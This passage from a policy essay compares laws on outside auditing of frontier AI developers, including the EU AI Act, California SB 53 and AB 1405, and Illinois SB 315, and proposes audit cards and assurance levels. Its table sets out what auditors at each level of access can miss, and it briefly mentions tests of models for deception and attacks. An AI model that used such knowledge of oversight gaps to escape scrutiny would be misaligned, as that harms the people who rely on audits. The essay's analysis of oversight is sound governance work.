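Under all of these laws, the developer picks its own auditor. Only the Commission can also send in experts of its own choosing.

### The European rules

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the evaluating. The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the code of practice, which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that signs must bring in independent evaluators and give them appropriate access, information and time, though the code doesn't set one level of access for every evaluation.

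A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The first exception gives the developer more discretion, because the developer makes the comparison itself.

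The developer sends its full report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties with fines, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. If a developer's documents don't show whether it complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, and can also request the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses or that supplies incomplete or misleading information. The American state laws don't give any regulator a comparable power to examine a model.

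### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

In June 2025 a working group advising California's governor recommended a "trust but verify" approach to advanced AI and named outside evaluation as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Advocates wanted compulsory audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law included the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

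The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a summary when they release a new frontier model. The summary must cover their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

SB 53 penalizes both omissions and false statements, so developers must say something about outside evaluators' involvement. But a developer could probably describe the "extent" of that involvement without naming the evaluators or revealing what they saw and found. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mentioned outside testers without naming them, might have been enough to comply.

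SB 53 does more to prevent undisclosed redactions. A developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something was removed, at least if the developer had first written it down.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first US law to require AI developers to hire an auditor. The duty to register with the state and the whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

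As written, the law gives the auditor broad access. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor gets all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that these materials include unredacted versions. For GPT-5, METR had three weeks of API access and a written checklist, which would probably not meet this requirement.

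According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, explain the audit's methods and declare any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer therefore can't conceal an unwelcome audit, whereas any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have done so by quietly withdrawing.

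The developer can still redact much of the audit report. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general might obtain it in an investigation. Until then, officials see the same version as the public and can't check whether the redactions go beyond what security requires.

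The auditor also measures the developer partly against a safety framework that the developer writes. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, including how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, but leaves much of the detail to the developer. Because vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones, a cautious company might respond to its first audit by promising less, and its published framework would then tell readers less than before.

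### How much the fines matter

The laws differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year might have a finding that would cost it $30 million to publish, perhaps through a delayed launch. If it hides the finding and someone exposes it, it still loses the $30 million and also pays a fine. These numbers are the author's own and leave out any loss of trust.

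| Law | Largest fine | Chance of exposure above which publishing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 5% |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 91% |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 97% |

The Illinois fine would hardly affect this developer's decision. Even for the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue. A regulator may never impose the European maximum, but even a tenth of it would make publishing cheaper than withholding once the chance of exposure passed one in three.

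In practice, the American laws probably have to influence companies through their reputations. A published audit that reports a "material deviation" gives customers, journalists and courts something specific to use against the company. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois law itself.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors that a state agency has designated as competent. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending an IVO.

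IVOs will report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any developer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A developer can benefit from this without publishing anything beforehand.

AB 1405 addresses partial access more directly. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law must register with the same agency. The auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). But the auditor gives this report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either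 of them to publish it, so readers of the developer's disclosures may not learn what the auditor couldn't see.

Legislators also softened one of the bill's rules on independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit. It still bars audit firms from assigning anyone who had a major role in the audited work at the developer within the previous 12 months.

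Many of the reviews described so far would fall outside AB 1405. For example, AISI's tests of whether a model will attack outside targets and Apollo's tests for deception don't audit a developer's compliance with California law.

### Audit cards

Readers could judge a partial audit much better if its report described what the auditor had seen. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of such facts in *Audit Cards*. The list could be a separate document or a section of a system card. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

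To see how much of this was already public, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups. Only 7 mentioned the evaluators' access, computing resources or time, and none of those earned the top mark for thoroughness. Only 3 covered how the developer chose the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those 3 tended to describe the people hired as a human comparison group rather than the auditors. No report specified what change to the model would make its findings out of date.

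Of 21 documents from the time, including laws, standards and company policies, only two required or recommended reporting what access an auditor had. These were the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its code of practice, and an international scientific report. None of the six company policies required or recommended it.

These scores measure only whether a report mentions something. A report that frankly describes a very poor audit could score well, and an audit card could contain false statements that nobody checks. Staufer and colleagues chose the reports for their focus on advanced models, so other AI audits may be better or worse.

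When a published audit doesn't state how much access the auditor had, readers can trust a limited audit too much and a thorough one too little. In the earlier example of an auditor who agrees with a developer's claim, readers ended up 97% confident if the auditor had seen everything and 86% confident if it had seen only evidence the developer chose. Readers who thought both kinds of auditor equally likely, and couldn't tell which one they had, would be about 92% confident in either case.

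The unraveling argument implies that nearly every report should describe the auditor's access, yet 13 of the 20 didn't. One likely reason is that readers hadn't learned to expect this information. Interviewees also told Staufer and colleagues that reports leave out details about evaluators because authors run out of time or assume that the technical description is enough. Requiring reports to describe the auditor's access would make omissions easier to interpret, with almost no risk to anyone's trade secrets.

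### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know what an auditor can justifiably conclude from a given amount of access. Each level adds to the access and methods of the one below.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal information | Standard tests bring out no dangerous ability, and documents show no glaring gaps | Abilities that need expert prompting, practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
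| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The developer ran the sampled tests as described and followed its policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and most deliberate fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model, internal communications, authority to examine anything | Conclusions about the whole company, including subtle errors | Some carefully organized deception |
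| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | No deception large enough to change the conclusion | Minor deceptions |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for disclosure. An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so it is unlikely to notice an unfavorable result the developer left out. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the internal tests and can catch a developer that published only its best scores. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use.

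METR's evaluation of GPT-5 resembles AAL-1. Apollo's work inside OpenAI is closer to AAL-2 in its access to the models, but falls short on staff interviews because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview. A level alone would not show that difference, so readers would also need an audit card.

In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready for use. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it, and that the top two levels might be feasible in 2027 at the earliest. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The Illinois law doesn't refer to these levels. An auditor with "all necessary materials" could reach AAL-2 on a company's records and decisions, but a compliance audit might involve little or no testing of the models.

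### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, and the auditors then reported far more honestly. None of these AI laws includes that reform, so the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whom to hire the next year. SB 315 does forbid the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and both SB 315 and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the audit's result.

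Even when this year's fee is fixed, an auditor has a large incentive to avoid writing a critical report. Suppose the auditor expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for five more years. If a critical report makes losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, it costs the auditor an average of $3 million in future fees.

In August 2026 the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raised this objection to all proposals for licensed private auditors. The largest is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 and not yet law when the essay appeared. It would require the biggest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help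 companies in court, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's risks would lose its own money if the model caused harm, so it would have a reason to assess those risks accurately.

Advocates of licensed auditors argue that governments understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it and can't rewrite their rules fast enough. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and regulation, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and hold them to safety outcomes. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. On this view, private auditors are closer to the technology than any agency, and competition between them raises technical standards.

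Competition could also reward the most lenient auditor, since developers are the customers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many contributors include Ball and Bri Treece of Fathom, acknowledges this risk and comes closest to addressing it. It calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. The contributors do not all endorse every proposal.

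In the example above, the auditor gains $3 million from being lenient. If losing its license would cost it $50 million of business, a 6% chance of losing the license for leniency would cancel that gain. The chance will be that high only if someone checks the auditor's work often enough. SB 813 lets the state suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports, but it does not provide for routine rechecks of audits like the backchecks in Gujarat.

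Insurance has its own weaknesses. The developer would presumably choose its insurer too. An insurer can't pay out more than it has, so it would have too little reason to worry about the largest catastrophes. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, which suggests that some don't want this business. An insurer wants accurate information for itself but has no particular reason to publish it, so insurance might make models safer without changing system cards.

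### Whether any law has changed disclosure yet

No one appears to have traced a documented change in developers' safety disclosures to one of these laws. By late November 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven months, and the Commission had held the power to fine for less than four months. None of the rules that require an independent audit or register auditors had taken effect.

Some developers disclosed more in 2026, but the Hugging Face attack, AISI's reports and public pressure all came in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much the laws contributed. A better test would compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold, who must publish the fuller report under SB 53, with those just below it. However, few companies train frontier models, so the groups would be tiny. Researchers could more easily score new evaluation reports with Staufer and colleagues'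 method, which gives a baseline from before any of these duties applied. They could then repeat the scoring once the first Illinois audits are public.
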